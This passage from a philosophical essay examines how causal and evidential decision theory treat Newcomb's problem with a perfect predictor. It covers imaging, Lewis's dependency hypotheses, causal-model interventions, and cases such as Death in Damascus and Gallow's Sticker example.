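Some philosophers doubt that an agent should have any credence about her own act while she is deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak claim, that she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, and a strong claim, that she should not assign probabilities to them at all.

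His argument for the strong claim uses a bet. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and is offered a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She can buy the ticket for $9.99, choose tea and make a cent, so she should accept any price below $10. If the price she is willing to pay measures her credence, she is already certain that she will choose tea. By the weak claim, coffee is then not an option. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than another, so a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up such credences.

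In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that an agent who doubts she would choose tea once she held the ticket may not want to buy it. He adds that being willing to buy the ticket and choose tea does not commit her to buying the ticket on its own. Levi answers that if buying the ticket and choosing tea is one of her options, she must believe that she would carry it out if she chose it. An agent who doubts this, he says, is no longer deliberating about both.

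Levi's reply justifies the price she would pay for the ticket, but not the inference from that price to her credence. Holding the ticket gives her another reason to choose tea, so the price is poor evidence of what she expected before anyone offered her the ticket. Levi himself says that his conclusion depends on equating betting rates with credences. He also grants that an agent can have credences about her options without being incoherent. His remaining objection, which Wolfgang Spohn shares, is that these credences are useless, because she can work out what tea is worth without knowing how likely she is to choose it.

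Alan Hájek rebuts many of the arguments for the strong claim in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests several uses for such credences. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that he missed the most plausible version of the view. As she puts it, an agent deliberating about what to do should not take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. Even this needs some restriction. Hedden discusses a professor who would do best to accept an invitation to write an article and then write it, but who expects to put off the writing forever if he accepts. He would be foolish to ignore this evidence when answering the invitation. But he might reasonably set aside a forecast of the answer itself, since he is about to settle that.

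Joyce's explanation of why that forecast is special allows the agent to have the credence. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that the agent's beliefs about the acts immediately available to her are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence outweighing any earlier correlation. In that sense, she is free to believe what she wants about what she will do. Ismael reaches a similar view by imagining an oracle that must predict which answer is about to appear on its own screen. Any answer it displays will be correct, and Ismael thinks a decision is much the same kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

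If the strong claim is right, an agent who is certain of a perfect match cannot have a credence about the contents of the opaque box, because it would give her a credence about her act. CDT could still recommend taking both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box at every credence, but it could not assign a value to either act. The weak claim is enough to create a problem when the boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million and is certain of the match does not regard taking both boxes as a serious possibility, so for Levi she is not choosing between the two acts. On Joyce's account she can still decide to take both, and her decision would give her evidence that the predictor was wrong.

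### Whether a perfectly predicted choice is a decision

Some philosophers have rejected the problem itself. J. L. Mackie wrote that the paradoxical situation, on its intended interpretation, "simply cannot occur". Joyce reports that Jeffrey came to think Newcomb problems are not decisions at all, because the agent has so much evidence linking her acts to the state of the world that she cannot see her choice as free or as a cause of what follows. Joyce replies, as noted above, that the agent's own decision can outweigh that evidence.

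José Luis Bermúdez uses the tickle defense to attack supposed real-life cases of Newcomb's problem. In one example, smoking does not cause lung disease, but an inherited condition causes both the disease and an urge to smoke. Someone who notices the urge already has evidence that she has the condition. Lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence, so EDT gives her no reason not to smoke. Bermúdez thinks this reasoning applies generally, because an agent faces Newcomb's problem as a dilemma only if she knows her own beliefs and desires well enough to see that the two theories conflict, and if she knows that much, her act gives her no further evidence about the state.

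This requires the predictor to rely on things the agent already knows about herself. The predictor might instead detect motives she is unaware of, or work out where her reasoning will lead before she has finished it. If she knew enough to infer the forecast, she would in effect be looking into a transparent box. And if the tickle defense succeeds, EDT and CDT agree about what she should do, which doesn't suggest that she has nothing to decide.

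A critic could also argue from the guarantee that the forecast is right. If something settles the agent's act independently of her deliberation, she has no decision to make. If her deliberation makes a difference, no one can guarantee a correct forecast until she has finished. Compatibilists, who think a free choice can have sufficient causes, reply, as the participant on LessWrong did, that a predictor may be able to foresee the outcome of her deliberation. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) observe that people with left-wing views are likely to support gun registration, and that we can predict this without casting doubt on their autonomy. They argue that the agent's choice is rational only if the causes leading to it from her earlier state include her reasoning. They admit that this doesn't help someone who thinks a free decision must be completely independent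 of earlier events. On that view, the problem is either incoherent or requires a supernatural predictor.

*Newcomb's Paradox*, a page on the physicists' research site Constructor Theory, argues that if a choice requires the agent to create new knowledge, nobody can know the result before that knowledge exists. A perfect predictor therefore has to run a simulation of her that does the same creative thinking. On this account, perfect prediction is compatible with real choice, but the simulation chooses before she does.

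Sobel's comparison with a man who is sure that one of two doors is sealed now looks less apt. The man expects that if he decided on the sealed door, he would try it and fail to get out. The agent expects no such failure with either box. Even if an infallible predictor and a fixed past mean that she will never reach the contrary decision, there is no decision she might reach that she believes she would be unable to carry out.

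## Where the contrary act enters the calculation

CDT has to assign a value to both acts, including whichever one contradicts the prediction. Causal decision theorists have written the theory's formula in three main ways, and one of them does not work as it stands when the prediction is perfect.

### Three formulas

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the agent's credences in conditionals about what would result if she performed an act. Robert Stalnaker had suggested this approach in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He had also proposed an account of when such conditionals are true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. "If she took both boxes, she would get $1,001,000" is true at a world if she gets that sum in the nearest world where she takes both. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*,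 these conditionals are useful because they track what an act can bring about.

The formula requires a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 if won. The bettor would lose either $99 or $100, but there may be no fact about which she would lose if she took the bet. In that case, "if she took the bet, she would lose $99" and "if she took the bet, she would lose $100" are both false. Both get credence zero, so the formula values a terrible bet at $0, the same as declining it. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the contents of the opaque box settle what each act would pay.

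Howard Sobel and James Joyce use imaging, which can handle the coin. For every world w and act A, an imaging function gives the probability that each world v would result if she did A in w. Call that probability w_A(v). She moves her credence in w to the worlds that would result, in those proportions, and then averages the values of the worlds where her credence ends up:

U(A) = Σ_w Cr(w) × Σ_v w_A(v) × V(v)

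U(A) is the act's expected utility, Cr(w) is her credence in w, and V(v) is how much she values v. If she already does A in w, most versions leave her credence in w where it is, a condition called strong centering.

EDT uses conditioning instead. To condition on an act, the agent discards every world in which she does not perform it and scales up her credences in the rest until they add to 1. Imaging also removes all credence from worlds without the act, but it moves that credence to specific other worlds rather than scaling up the rest.

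Lewis's formula uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K says, as specifically as possible, how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Exactly one is true, and she usually does not know which. Lewis defined

U(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) × V(AK)

where V(AK) is the expected value of the world given that she does A and K is true. This is the way EDT values a proposition, so Lewis used evidential reasoning within each hypothesis. CDT and EDT differ in how they weight the hypotheses. Lewis weighted each by her credence in it, whereas EDT would weight it by her credence in it given the act. News about which hypothesis is true therefore cannot raise the value of an act.

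Gallow shows that Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's if there is always a definite outcome that each act would have, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Imaging agrees with both formulas in those cases and also covers some cases where even the chances of an outcome are indefinite. But the proof assumes that every term in Lewis's formula has a value, and when the prediction is perfect, some terms have none.

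### Newcomb's problem with a perfect prediction

Newcomb's problem has four relevant worlds, since the agent takes one box or both and the opaque box is full or empty. Let p be her credence that she will take one box. With a perfect prediction, p is also her credence that the opaque box is full, and she gives zero credence to the two worlds in which her act doesn't match the prediction.

| | One box, full | Both boxes, full | One box, empty | Both boxes, empty |
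|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Her credence | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Imaged on one-boxing | p | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Imaged on two-boxing | 0 | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| Conditioned on one-boxing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditioned on two-boxing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To value two-boxing, she starts with the worlds that have credence. In one of them she takes both boxes already, so its credence of 1 − p stays put. In the other she takes one box and finds the million. If she took both boxes there, the opaque box would still be full, so the credence p moves to the world in which she takes both and gets $1,001,000. This is a mismatch world, and she gave it no credence to begin with. The expected utility is

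U(two) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000.

To value one-boxing, she leaves p where it is. The remaining 1 − p moves from the world in which she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 to the other mismatch world, in which she takes one box and finds it empty:

U(one) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p. If p is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The mismatch world with the full box contributes $500,500 of that $501,000, and the world in which she takes both boxes as predicted contributes the other $500. So about 99.9 percent of the value CDT gives two-boxing comes from a world she is certain is not actual.

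The $501,000 is the average of what two-boxing would get her in each of the two worlds she might be in, not a forecast of her winnings.

Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same result. Her credence that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both boxes is p, even though her credence that she will take both and get that amount is zero. These credences can differ because the conditional is true in the world where she takes one box and finds the million.

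### The act she does not choose

A perfect prediction matches whichever act the agent performs, so the act she does not perform is always the contrary act. At the actual world, CDT assigns the act she performs the value of what actually happens. It assigns the contrary act the value of what would happen if she performed it and the prediction stayed the same, which is a case where the prediction is wrong. If she had a hundred boxes to choose from, ninety-nine of the acts would be contrary acts, and comparing the act she performs with any of them under CDT would require a case that she is certain will not occur.

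A fallible predictor sometimes predicts the act the agent does not choose. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent has a credence of 0.01 that her act will falsify the prediction and that the other act would have matched it.

CDT could exclude the mismatch worlds by counting only worlds in which she actually performs the act. Schwarz considers the resulting formula in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* as one reading of Sobel, and calls it "surely crazy". Suppose someone can have $0.50 or $1.00 and has a credence of only 0.1 that she will take the dollar. The formula gives the dollar a value of 0.1 × $1.00 = $0.10 and the fifty cents a value of 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45, so it recommends the smaller sum. Any act she is certain she won't choose gets a value of zero.

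In Newcomb's problem, this formula would give one-boxing $1,000,000p and two-boxing $1,000(1 − p). Dividing each figure by her credence in the act would correct the weights, but it gives $1,000,000 and $1,000, the same values as EDT. A causal decision theorist who wants to leave out the mismatch worlds needs a different correction.

### The missing values in Lewis's formula

In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses. According to Full, the opaque box holds the million whatever she does, so taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. According to Empty, the acts would yield nothing and $1,000. Lewis's formula for two-boxing is

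U(two) = p × V(two & Full) + (1 − p) × V(two & Empty).

To find V(two & Full), she averages the values of worlds, weighting each by her credence in it given that she takes both boxes and Full is true. The credence in Y given X is usually defined as Cr(X and Y)/Cr(X). With a perfect prediction, Cr(two & Full) is zero, so the ratio is 0/0 and V(two & Full) is undefined. The formula then gives no value to two-boxing, because the undefined term has weight p. It gives no value to one-boxing either, because V(one & Empty) is undefined for the same reason. Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, which conditions on an act together with the factors outside the agent's influence, has the same problem.

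Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, explains that Lewis had to assume that an agent who gives a hypothesis some credence is never certain that the hypothesis and an act will not occur together. Lewis defended the assumption by equating absolute certainty with a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what", which he thought objectionable. Strictly, then, his 1981 formula does not cover a perfect prediction. It covers any prediction that is less than perfect, however reliable, and two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead in those cases.

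The objection to absolute certainty may be right, but Lewis had a reason not to rely too heavily on it. As Rabinowicz points out, Lewis also held that decision theory should advise people on the basis of their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are rational. Rabinowicz used this point against the idea that Lewis could ignore people who think they have premonitions, but it applies equally to someone who is certain about a forecast. Even if she is wrong to be certain, she still has to choose, and Lewis's formula gives no recommendation.

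Treating conditional credence as basic, rather than defining it as a ratio, can fill the gap. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both developed theories of probability that take this approach. An agent can then have a credence in Y given X even when her credence in X is zero. For example, a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting the exact center of a board, but given that it does, the probability that it hits the center is surely 1.

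In Newcomb's problem, this is enough to restore Lewis's formula. If the agent takes both boxes and Full is true, it follows that she gets $1,001,000. Whatever follows from a condition has probability 1 given that condition, so V(two & Full) is $1,001,000. Similarly, V(one & Empty) is $0. The formula then gives the same totals as imaging, and the agent needs no new opinions. If an act and a hypothesis together left open something she cared about, she would need an opinion about how likely it was in a case she was certain would not arise.

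Using primitive conditional credences meets the objection that CDT divides by zero, but only if the mismatch is a coherent possibility. The combination can have credence zero, but it can't be contradictory. In Popper's theory, every proposition has probability 1 given a contradiction. If "two & Full" were contradictory, the agent would be certain, given that condition, that she gets $1,001,000 and also that she gets nothing.

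Imaging needs less repair. Rabinowicz notes that Sobel's formula requires the imaging function to have a value for every option at each world to which the agent gives positive credence. The formula does not require her to give any credence to the worlds that the function selects. Joyce's 1999 version has the same structure. Gallow quotes him describing decision making as "an essentially subjunctive endeavor", in which one asks what would happen if one performed each act. An agent can answer that question without thinking that what she describes might actually happen.

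Joyce was wary of assuming that there are always definite chances of what would happen. He required only that the imaged credence in an outcome fall between two bounds that come from the agent's expectations about those chances. Gallow offers a way to stay within these bounds by averaging the chances using the agent's credences given the strongest proposition that would be true if she performed the act. With a perfect prediction, that proposition has credence zero when the act is the contrary one, so this construction would need primitive conditional credences too. The imaging function can instead be taken as basic, as in Joyce's formula. The calculation then requires that the mismatch world be possible, but not that the agent give it any credence.

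### Why the box stays full

The calculations so far assume that a full box would still be full if she took both. If imaging allowed backtracking, as Horgan wanted, it would instead move her credence that the box is full to the world where she takes both and gets $1,000, and no credence would go to a world where the prediction is wrong. CDT therefore needs a rule about which facts imaging must hold fixed.

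In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow proposes a rule he calls Causal Independence. If something does not depend causally on the agent's choice, imaging must move her credence from each world only to worlds that agree with it about that thing. Imaging on an act must also lead to worlds where she performs it, and together these two requirements determine the result in Newcomb's problem. From a world where the opaque box is full, imaging on two-boxing must lead to a world where she takes both boxes and the opaque one is still full, so the prediction does not match her choice.

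Causal Independence does not require holding the forecast's accuracy fixed, because that accuracy depends partly on what she does, just as the accuracy of a guess about a coin depends partly on how the coin lands. She is equally certain that the forecast is accurate whichever act she considers, but her certainty does not make its accuracy causally independent of her choice. Versions of CDT that use interventions in causal models similarly hold fixed every variable that the act does not influence.

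Gallow's main argument for the rule comes from a case without a predictor. Someone can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, for a net gain of $100 or a loss of $50. Before she decides, an oracle who sees the future tells her that the coin will land tails, so she knows the bet would lose. If imaging uses the coin's chances, as Lewis's version in effect does, betting is worth half of $100 minus half of $50, or $25, regardless of what the oracle said, and CDT recommends it. Gallow considers this terrible advice. Her choice does not affect how the coin lands, so under Causal Independence the coin still lands tails when she supposes that she bets. The bet is then worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

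Strong centering alone would not have fixed the problem, because it corrects the value of betting only in worlds where she actually bets. In worlds where she refuses, betting would still be worth $25, so its expected utility would be $25 minus $75 times her credence that she will bet. Under CDT, she should then refuse if this credence was above one third and bet if it was below.

The coin case supports Causal Independence well, but someone who objects to mismatch worlds can explain it differently. When imaging uses the coin's chances, half of the credence goes to worlds where she bets and the coin lands heads, even though she is certain this will not happen. Perhaps the mistake is giving those worlds any weight. Both explanations lead to the right choice about the coin. They conflict in Newcomb's problem, because Causal Independence moves credence onto worlds she has ruled out. The coin case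 therefore cannot establish that CDT treats a perfect prediction correctly.

Gallow's case No Difference shows more clearly what the rule implies. The agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Each box contains $100 if she was predicted to take Lefty, and $10 if she was predicted to take Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate.

Under EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10. Under CDT, each is worth $100 times the agent's credence that she will take Lefty plus $10 times her credence that she will take Righty. If she is evenly divided, that comes to $55 each. For Righty, $50 of this comes from the mismatch world where she takes Righty and finds $100. Unlike Newcomb's problem, this case has no extra thousand and no dominance argument. Because the boxes have the same contents, she has no more reason under CDT to take one than the other.

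Gallow thinks an illusion of control explains why many people will feel that she should obviously take Lefty, a choice he agrees is intuitive. As she leans toward Lefty, she becomes more confident that the boxes contain $100. She can therefore control what it is rational for her to believe about the money, which is easy to confuse with controlling the money itself.

To dispel the illusion, Gallow suggests looking inside the boxes and then watching a friend choose. If both contain $100, she seems to gain nothing by taking Lefty rather than Righty. A friend who follows evidential decision theory would still pay up to $90 to take Lefty, and the observer would think she was wasting her money.

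The observer's reasoning is hard to resist, but it still relies on the disputed comparison. An observer who sees $100 in both boxes, and who shares the friend's certainty about the prediction, knows that the friend will take Lefty. The thought that the friend could have had the same $100 from Righty concerns a mismatch between choice and prediction. Someone who accepts that thought will find the test persuasive, but someone who thinks a mismatch is irrelevant to the value of an act will raise the same objection to the observer's reasoning. The test does show that anyone who raises this objection must accept that $90 might be well spent on a choice between two identical boxes.

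### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem and No Difference, the matching worlds contribute something to the value of each act as long as she gives both acts some credence. They contribute nothing in another well-known case, *Death in Damascus*. Gibbard and Harper (1978) retell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

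Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at the appointed time. The man knows this and must choose between Aleppo and Damascus. To simplify the mathematics, Gallow assumes that the prediction behind the appointment is perfect. Let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0.

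| | In Aleppo, Death in Aleppo | In Damascus, Death in Aleppo | In Aleppo, Death in Damascus | In Damascus, Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| His credence | a | 0 | 0 | 1 − a |
| Imaged on Aleppo | a | 0 | 1 − a | 0 |
| Imaged on Damascus | 0 | a | 0 | 1 − a |

His choice does not affect where Death is waiting, so imaging leaves Death in the same city. The expected utility of Aleppo is therefore 1 − a, and that of Damascus is a. Both values come entirely from worlds where he escapes, but he is certain that the actual world is one where he dies.

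If he is 90 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo, CDT gives Aleppo a utility of 0.1 and Damascus a utility of 0.9, so it recommends Damascus. Yet he is certain that if he goes to Damascus, he will die there. Once he becomes confident that he will follow this recommendation, the utilities reverse and CDT recommends Aleppo. The objection is that he knows he will die in whichever city he chooses, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 should not matter to him, because it measures his prospects of an escape he has ruled out.

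Gallow calls the thought that the choice does not matter a "fatalistic illusion". He thinks it reverses the mistake people make about Lefty and Righty. The man is certain he will die whichever city he has in mind, so he cannot control that belief, but he can control whether he dies. If Death is in Aleppo, going to Damascus would save him. Gallow again imagines a friend who can see where Death is waiting. The friend would think one city was better than the other. If Death was in Aleppo, she would desperately want the man to go to Damascus, even though she knew he wouldn't.

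This reply shows that the contrary act can matter to someone who knows the forecast. The friend's wish makes sense, but the man cannot act on it because he does not know which city she has in mind. He knows only that she will wish he had gone to the city he did not choose. CDT combines her two possible wishes by weighting them with his credences about where he will go, and those credences change as he deliberates.

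Another of Gallow's examples makes a better case for giving weight to worlds that the agent has ruled out. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 90 percent with armor and 10 percent without it, and armor would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he buys the armor and survives, he would very probably have died without it, so the armor was worth the price even though he was already certain that he would survive. A theory that ignored every world in which he dies could not explain why the armor was worth buying.

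A fatalist could accept this account of the armor and still deny that it gives the pauper a reason to buy it, since the pauper already knows he will survive. CDT does not always recommend buying it either. Suppose death is worth 0 if he has spent his savings and 1 if he has kept them, and survival is worth 10 and 11 respectively. Buying then has the higher expected utility only when his credence that he will buy is above one fifth. Below that, CDT recommends keeping his money.

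Gallow thinks this sensitivity to the agent's predictions about himself is a real problem for CDT, because permission to do something should not disappear when a person does it. But he denies that the problem has anything special to do with certainty about the future, and Death in Damascus supports him. Suppose Death is right only 99 percent of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If the man is 90 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo, the utilities become 0.108 for Aleppo and 0.892 for Damascus. His credence that he will escape is now 0.01 instead of zero, but CDT's advice still reverses when his credence that he will go to Aleppo passes one half.

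## Interventions on a predicted act

Causal models offer another way to work out what an act would bring about. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and rules for how each variable depends on its direct causes. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) illustrates the method with a firing squad example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, both executioners fire and the prisoner dies. Neither executioner fires without the signal, and one shot is enough to kill.

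The two executioners always do the same thing, but we can use the model to work out what would happen if one of them fired when the court had given no order. We replace the rule that this executioner fires only on the captain's signal with "he fires", and leave the other rules alone. The captain still hasn't signaled, so the other executioner still doesn't fire, and one bullet kills the prisoner. This change to the model is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes.

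### The boxes as a causal model

Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, draws the obvious graph for Newcomb's problem. The agent's earlier state, her disposition to one-box or two-box, causes both the forecast and the act. The forecast and the act together cause the payoff:

Forecast ← Earlier state → Act

Forecast → Payoff ← Act

If the prediction is perfect, three rules complete the model:

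- The forecast matches the earlier state.
- The act matches the earlier state.
- The payoff is $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing, plus $1,000 if she takes both boxes.

Accuracy does not appear in any of these rules. The forecast is always right because the same state determines both it and the act, much as the executioners act alike because they obey the same captain.

In a model like this, the probability of a complete course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable's value given its direct causes. Writing s for the state, f for the forecast, a for the act and m for the payoff,

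Pr(s, f, a, m) = Pr(s) × Pr(f | s) × Pr(a | s) × Pr(m | f, a).

Pearl writes do(a) for an intervention that sets the act to a. To calculate its results, we delete the factor Pr(a | s), which describes how the act usually comes about, and keep the rest:

Pr(s, f, m | do(a)) = Pr(s) × Pr(f | s) × Pr(m | f, a).

This is the truncated factorization. Suppose the agent's credence that she is in the one-boxing state is 0.7. The forecast is then one-boxing with probability 0.7, and the intervention doesn't change that, because the forecast is not an effect of the act. So

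do(two-box): 0.7 × $1,001,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $701,000

do(one-box): 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700,000.

Imaging gives these values when her credence in one-boxing is 0.7. In the model, the intervention do(two-box) raises the probability of a mismatch from zero to 0.7.

### A payoff that nobody has observed

Suppose a statistician has the records of a million games against a perfect predictor and wants to estimate what two-boxing does to a player's winnings. Simply comparing the two groups of players would mislead her, because they faced different forecasts. The usual remedy is to compare players who faced the same forecast and then average over the forecasts:

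Pr(m | do(a)) = Σ_f Pr(f) × Pr(m | a, f).

This requires every combination of act and forecast to have positive probability, a condition called positivity. Her records fail it under both forecasts. Every player who took one box won $1,000,000, and every player who took both won $1,000. Nobody took both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing, so the probability of a payoff given that combination is 0/0, which is undefined, as in Lewis's formula.

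The gap could change the recommendation. The rules might have a clause, unknown to the statistician, that cancels the million if someone takes both boxes while the opaque one is full. Two-boxing would then pay $1,000 under either forecast, so do(two-box) would be worth $1,000, do(one-box) would still be worth $700,000, and CDT would recommend one box. The records would be the same with or without the clause, because nobody facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes while the opaque one is full.

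If a predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the records would contain about ten thousand mismatches, enough to show whether the clause exists. At 99.9999 percent, they would contain about one. So perfect and almost perfect predictions differ in what people can learn by watching, even though CDT recommends the same act in both cases.

The agent, however, already knows the payoff rule, which covers all four combinations of act and forecast, so she does not have to infer the payoffs from past games. The rule is also easy to check in other ways. For example, a bystander whose behavior nobody had predicted could take both boxes while the million was inside and count $1,001,000.

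To use this rule, she must assume that it still holds under the intervention, so that the boxes pay out in the same way however her act comes about. This assumption is substantive, but modest for boxes of cash that nobody will touch again. Someone who suspects that the act affects the contents will reject the assumption.

In the model, the intervention can break the match between forecast and act without changing the payoff rule, even though both have perfect records. The match results from two mechanisms, and the intervention replaces one of them. The executioners always fire together for a similar reason. Making one fire without a signal would break that regularity but would give us no reason to doubt that bullets kill.

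This answer depends on the graph, which we can't infer from the records either. If an arrow ran from the act to the forecast, the records would look the same, but an intervention on the act would change the forecast, and CDT would recommend taking one box. The LessWrong proposal to merge act and forecast into a single variable has the same effect, since setting that variable sets both. The story favors the common-cause graph, because the predictor examined the agent yesterday and cannot see what she does today.

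### What the intervention stands for

Nothing in Newcomb's problem corresponds to cutting the act off from its causes. The agent's earlier state leads to her act, and the predictor relies on this. So it is fair to ask what the intervention "do(two-box)" describes.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists concerns whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. They proposed that both sides can value acts with conditional probabilities, as evidential decision theory does. An agent who sees her choice as an ordinary event conditions on the event "I take both boxes" and learns something about the forecast. If she sees her choice as an intervention, she conditions on a separate cause that makes her take both boxes. This cause has no connection with her earlier state,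 so she learns nothing about the forecast.

An agent who is certain that the forecast matches her act, but unsure what the forecast was, must give credence zero to an intervention that is independent of her earlier state and makes her take both boxes. If the intervention had a 1 percent chance of happening, and there were a 70 percent chance that the forecast was one-boxing, the chance of a mismatch would be at least 0.7 percent. She can't condition on the intervention in the ordinary way, because that would again mean dividing by zero.

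Schwarz shows that the difficulty can also arise with a fallible predictor. If the agent's earlier state completely determines her act and the predictor errs only because his evidence about that state is imperfect, there is still nothing to cut the act off from its causes. Schwarz doesn't think this deprives her of a real choice, and he notes that even robots face decisions.

Such a cause wouldn't help even if it existed. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make her take one box or both, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense. But the agent doesn't control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires, so it would be strange to evaluate her options by supposing that a spasm had moved her hand.

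### The intervention as a way of calculating

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern distinguishes Glymour and Meek's approach from Pearl's, in which do(x) marks a special kind of supposition rather than an event one conditions on. The truncated factorization deletes a factor and multiplies the others. It never divides by the probability of an intervention, so it works even if that probability is zero.

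The objection that a predicted agent is not really cut off from the causes of her act is much weaker on this reading. Schwarz gives an example in which people who take some substance have a lower rate of a disease, but only because they are more careful about their health and exercise more. To find out what the substance does, researchers give it to some people and a placebo to others, which separates taking it from caring about one's health. What they learn also applies to somebody who takes the substance because she has always been careful, since her reasons for taking it don't alter its effects. In the same way, the agent can use an intervention to calculate what two-boxing would do for her without believing that her choice has no causes.

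This defends the calculation against the complaint that it misdescribes the agent, but it doesn't explain how she could have come to act against her state. This question doesn't arise in the firing squad example because an executioner might fire by accident or out of malice, and the model leaves those causes out. If the agent's earlier state and the laws of nature together guarantee her act, the model may have omitted no cause that could have made her act differently.

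Schwarz also objects that interventions are redundant. He proposes treating Newcomb's problem as involving two causal models with the same graph, one in which the predictor is certain to forecast one-boxing and one in which he is certain to forecast two-boxing. If the agent weights the models by her credences and conditions on the act only within each model, two-boxing has the higher expected utility without any intervention. This is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models in the role of dependency hypotheses.

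For a fallible predictor, that is a good reason to do without the do-operator. But if the prediction is perfect, this theory again has undefined terms unless the agent has primitive conditional credences. The do-operator gets the missing payoff directly from the payoff rule. So interventions are not quite redundant when the prediction is perfect, which is the case where CDT has the most trouble with its formulas.

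### Choosing as one's own intervention

Some philosophers want interventions to be more than a calculating device, because they want to keep the principle behind EDT that one should do whatever makes good results most probable. This requires the agent to see her own choice as an intervention. Stern admits in *The Chances of Choices* that this can be unreasonable in Newcomb's problem. An agent who sees herself as intervening must see the predictor as unable to predict her, and she has no reason to think she is an exception to his record.

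According to Stern, interventionists can reply that a choice is genuine only if the other factors under consideration don't cause it, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but she should decide what to do on the assumption that she is.

This advice may be acceptable against a reliable but imperfect predictor, just as it can make sense to prepare for an unlikely emergency because that is when preparation matters. It is much less appealing when the agent is certain that her act matches the prediction, since she then has zero credence that the advice applies to her. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, discusses how confident agents are that they are intervening, and a perfect prediction puts that confidence at zero. Giving this reply also means conceding that a perfectly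 predicted agent doesn't really choose, which most defenders of CDT would rather deny and a compatibilist doesn't need to concede.

Even an agent who sees herself as intervening may not arrive at CDT's recommendations. In Stern's example, someone is sure that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai have no causal connection. One meteorologist gives each a chance of 0.8 and another gives each 0.4. She has no idea which meteorologist is right, so her credence in bad air is 0.6. If she sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust the first meteorologist more, and her credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. Similarly, an intervention can be evidence about something it doesn't affect if the agent is unsure of the relevant chances.

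Stern's solution requires that, immediately before somebody makes a genuine choice, she has the same chance of choosing each option. Her choice then can't favor one hypothesis about the chances over another, because all of them gave it the same probability.

The condition fits badly with Newcomb's problem. If the whole past leaves each of two acts with a chance of one half, any forecast from yesterday has a chance of one half of being right. No predictor who works from the past could then be right more than half the time in the long run. An agent could be certain that such a forecast was right only if she had some other source of information, such as news from the future.

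### Evidence about the effects of the choice

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, applies causal models to "exotic" situations, such as ones with crystal balls and time travelers. In these situations an agent has evidence about the effects of a choice she hasn't made yet, and it matters when she takes that evidence into account. Orthodox CDT has her update on all her evidence and then work out what each act would bring about. Hitchcock instead has her start with the probabilities she would have without the evidence, intervene on the act, and then condition on the evidence. Gallow proves that the order makes no difference if the evidence doesn't concern anything causally downstream of the act.

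The order does matter in a case called Sticker, which Gallow adapts from John Roberts. On Christmas Eve there are two gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal, and you don't know which is which. You have a sticker to put on one of them. The sticker doesn't affect who gets which gift. An oracle then tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will be the one with the toy.

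Suppose that before hearing the oracle you thought you were equally likely to have the toy or the coal, equally likely to put the sticker on either gift, and that these were independent. Let the toy be worth 1 and the coal 0. If you first condition on the oracle's prediction, two possibilities remain, each with credence one half. Either you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, or you have the coal and will put it on your sister's. Moving the sticker doesn't change the gifts, so each choice has an expected value of one half, and the two are equally good according to CDT.

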